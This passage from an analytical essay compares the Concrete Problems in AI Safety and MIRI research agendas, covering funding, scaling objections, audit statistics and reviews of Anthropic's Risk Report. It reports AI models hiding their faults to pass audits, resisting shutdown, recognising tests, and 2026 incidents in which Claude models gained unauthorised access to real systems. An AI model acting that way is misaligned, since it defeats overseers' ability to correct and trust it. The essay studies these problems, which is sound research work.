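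MIRI's shortage of people is another strong explanation, since three researchers who soon moved on could not have produced a large literature under any framing. But this explanation isn't fully independent of the framing, because MIRI reduced its work on the agenda partly because it found the problems less tractable. People may give up sooner on a problem if they can't tell whether they are making progress.

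Lack of money explains less of the difference in experiments. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the funder followed its first grant of $500,000 with $3.75 million over three years, although the agenda's researchers were dispersing by then. It gave about $2.7 million more in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

The reason for the 2017 increase supports the argument for concreteness. Open Philanthropy had found it difficult to judge the technical quality of MIRI's research. It increased the grant largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety gave a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. It had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic. The funder remained sceptical overall, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a nontrivial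 chance of being extremely valuable. Abstract work can win support, but it may have to wait for an expert who can recognise its value, whereas almost anyone can judge a concrete result such as whether a robot has broken fewer vases.

The largest change after 2016 was the turn to language models, which neither group fully foresaw. Amodei and colleagues correctly expected more reinforcement learning, more complex environments and more autonomy, but their example of a language model going wrong was one that confidently produced offensive text. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that answers questions as a particular person would, but they didn't expect this to become the main way of building AI. Once one network could write code, use tools and evaluate another network's output, researchers could test for many of the failures on both lists by writing a prompt.

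### Comparing problems within each list

If a concrete framing were decisive, the problems in Concrete Problems should have done better as a group than MIRI's. The table sorts the clearer cases, leaving out distributional shift, which was a large field throughout, and three of MIRI's problems that changed too much to classify.

| | Research grew with language models | Research stayed mostly in simulated worlds, or faded |
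|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems | Reward hacking, scalable oversight | Side effects, safe exploration |
| MIRI agenda | Informed oversight, mild optimization, averting instrumental incentives | Impact measures, conservative concepts |

Both lists have problems in both columns. Resistance to shutdown was among the most speculative topics of 2016, and researchers have now tested for it in dozens of models. Researchers could already run the vase experiment in 2016, but research on side effects has only recently begun to move beyond small worlds. The columns differ mainly in whether a language model can show the failure without a specially built environment.

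The problems that appear on both lists are especially informative because their subject is roughly the same while the framing differs. Side effects and impact measures had the same outcome, as did scalable and informed oversight, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the framing. This evidence is weak, though, because each pair grew into a single literature, and Concrete Problems may have started both literatures.

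Shutdown resistance arguably became a concrete problem once models could resist shutdown. If so, the argument's first premise holds, since experiments do follow when suitable systems exist. But concreteness in this sense depends on technology, so different wording in 2016 could not have made the problem concrete. The framing of Concrete Problems probably mattered most in its first few years, when it gave reinforcement learning researchers something to try. After that, the arrival of capable language models explains more of the experiments than the framing does.

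### MIRI's scaling objection

MIRI can also reply that the number of experiments is the wrong measure. Taylor and colleagues would not count a method as progress if it works on today's systems but will predictably fail on far more capable ones, however many papers describe it. Citing Christiano, they added that if alignment techniques can't scale with intelligence, large gaps will open between what people can achieve safely with AI and what they can achieve efficiently, and developers will be under pressure to choose efficiency.

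The objection is strongest when a system has a reason to hide its faults. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that a system with the wrong objective has an incentive to conceal the defect from programmers who would repair it. Passing a test then means less as the system becomes more capable. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned. An aligned model passes an audit 99% of the time, and a misaligned one passes with probability m. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is:

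0.1 × m / (0.1 × m + 0.9 × 0.99)

If misaligned models hide their faults poorly and pass the audit only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 2%. If they hide their faults well enough to pass 99% of the time, the chance stays at about 10%, and the developer learns almost nothing from the audit.

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the MIRI agenda, later took the point further with David Krueger. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they warned that techniques that work on present systems but don't generalise to more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. On this view, some successful experiments could do harm, because developers might rely for too long on the methods they tested.

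The best reply is that researchers usually can't tell in advance which methods will fail. They can sometimes predict how a method will break, as with a reward based on what people can see, but they have to try many methods to find out. Methods that nobody can test are also hard to improve. Taylor and colleagues' proposal for telling a real sandwich from a simulated one needed work that the agenda's researchers don't seem to have done, whereas Carey's experiments showed where quantilizers helped and where they didn't. Mathematical guarantees don't avoid the difficulty either, because they depend on assumptions that may still be false when a system is more powerful.

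Researchers can also test the scaling objection by measuring how a method's results change as systems become more capable. Gao and colleagues did this for learned rewards, and Engels and colleagues for oversight. The trend may not continue if behaviour changes abruptly beyond the last measurement, but results that are already getting worse are a useful warning. Critch and Krueger saw the question of which techniques will generalise as an important source of research problems.

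### How much assurance experiments have given

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives some idea of how far the experimental approach has come. It argues that misalignment in Anthropic's models poses a low risk of catastrophe, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and partly because they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of their behaviour and that Anthropic has missed. For the second claim, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately hostile training, an examination of how it trained the present models, and alignment tests. Most of this is the kind of evidence that Amodei and colleagues wanted researchers to collect.

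Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Taylor and colleagues had made much the same point about the mild optimizers of 2016, which were safe only because they weren't capable of optimizing harder.

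This kind of safety weakens as models improve. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more access to private data and examined a different danger, that models might automate AI research. It also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its own argument, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. These are two of the main reasons to take MIRI's objection seriously.

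Jurkovic and colleagues called their review of the misalignment section relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. The review doesn't show that more theory would have given better assurance, since nobody has produced a comparable safety case from theory. The reviewers could find the gaps in Anthropic's argument because Anthropic had made specific claims and described its evidence.

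How worrying this is depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic looks very good to people who think the problems are difficult but solvable with its approaches. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

### Critics of both framings

Both lists are mainly about systems that don't do what their designers intended. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five concrete problems with real cases and found that the failures often had other causes.

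Their cases for safe exploration are two fatal car crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Managers could review drivers' behavior but rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and the driver had come to rely on the system too much. In both cars, a person could have intervened but didn't. Many of the remedies on the two 2016 lists also leave difficult decisions to a person, and the lists barely address how to keep that person alert.

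Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson. A Houston hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so the system learned from medical guidelines and journals. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The programme closed before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe suggest that developers should sometimes accept that a job is unsuited to machine learning, a simpler remedy than any on the two lists.

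Their example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led subscribers to sue over the exposure of their private records. Netflix gained from better recommendations, while its customers bore the privacy risk. Amodei and colleagues had recognised that the real aim of avoiding side effects is to protect other people's interests. But their methods are for designers who want to prevent harm, and are of little use when the designer profits from it.

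A few selected cases can't show how often accidents have such causes, and the technical faults were real. If Uber's software had recognised the pedestrian, the driver's phone would have mattered less. Amodei and colleagues had also deliberately set privacy and fairness aside as separate subjects, so the criticism is partly about what the list should have covered. It applies at least as much to MIRI's list, and Dobbe also makes it against more recent safety research in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

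The incidents of 2026 support Raji and Dobbe's view that AI safety researchers neglect ordinary engineering mistakes. Three times, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after someone misconfigured an outside company's test environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both 2016 lists cover the risk of a model doing harm in pursuit of a narrow task, but not the misconfiguration.

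Critch and Krueger criticised the way researchers explain their work, writing in 2020 that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. Their judgement seems to cover the MIRI agenda, an earlier paper of Critch's, since they list it among related agendas. One reason they gave is that most work relevant to existential safety is also relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics, and researchers tend to explain it through those problems to be concrete. They cited Concrete Problems in support. They considered the overlap in relevance "a feature, not a bug" because it could lead to useful collaboration.

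It also means that the two framings differ more in presentation than in motive. A researcher who publishes an experiment about a vase may be worried about superintelligence without mentioning it in the paper. Critch and Krueger also questioned whether it is enough to study one person delegating work to one AI system, a doubt that applies to both lists. They grouped their own 29 research directions by whether they involved one or many people and one or many AI systems.

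### Four measures of productivity

The two lists compare differently depending on what counts as a product:

| Measure | Which list leads | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Concrete Problems, clearly | More follow-up research and far more citations |
| Methods in use | Concrete Problems | Training on human comparisons |
| Failures foreseen | The MIRI agenda, narrowly | Resistance to shutdown and deception of overseers |
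| Guarantees obtained | Neither, for systems in use | The known guarantees need conditions that real systems don't meet |

Paper counts somewhat understate the research that followed MIRI's agenda. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 AI safety papers published up to July 2025. Most came from the websites of research groups, including MIRI, because no peer-reviewed conference was devoted only to AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts because they usually lack the necessary publication data, but acknowledged that researchers often discuss new safety work in them. Much of the work that followed MIRI's agenda appeared in such posts. The survey also excluded research on single applications, such as safe AI for electrical grids, which would leave out some practical work on safe exploration. The gap in research between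 the two lists is probably too wide for a better count to reverse.

Concrete Problems is ahead if we judge the two lists by the methods developers use, because of the human-comparison experiments. Developers also use methods close to topics on MIRI's list, such as imitating human text, but they mostly didn't get them from MIRI. This measure shows which methods developers find useful, but a system that uses them may still be dangerous.

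MIRI showed slightly more foresight than Amodei and colleagues. It treated resistance to shutdown and the deception of overseers as central problems, and researchers have since observed both in tests of language models. Some of the credit belongs to Omohundro and Bostrom, because MIRI drew on their arguments. Amodei and colleagues came close, since they anticipated reward hacking and agents that see through trip wires.

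MIRI's own standard was guarantees. Amodei and colleagues mention that engineers had formally verified the entire US federal system for preventing aircraft collisions, but add that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. Nobody has a comparable proof for a leading language model. The guarantees for quantilizers and KWIK learners are older than the MIRI agenda, and they depend on strong assumptions: quantilizers need a trusted distribution of actions, and KWIK learners need a set of hypotheses that includes the right one. MIRI's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a large number of experiments amounts to progress on advanced AI, but its own agenda also made little progress by the same standard.
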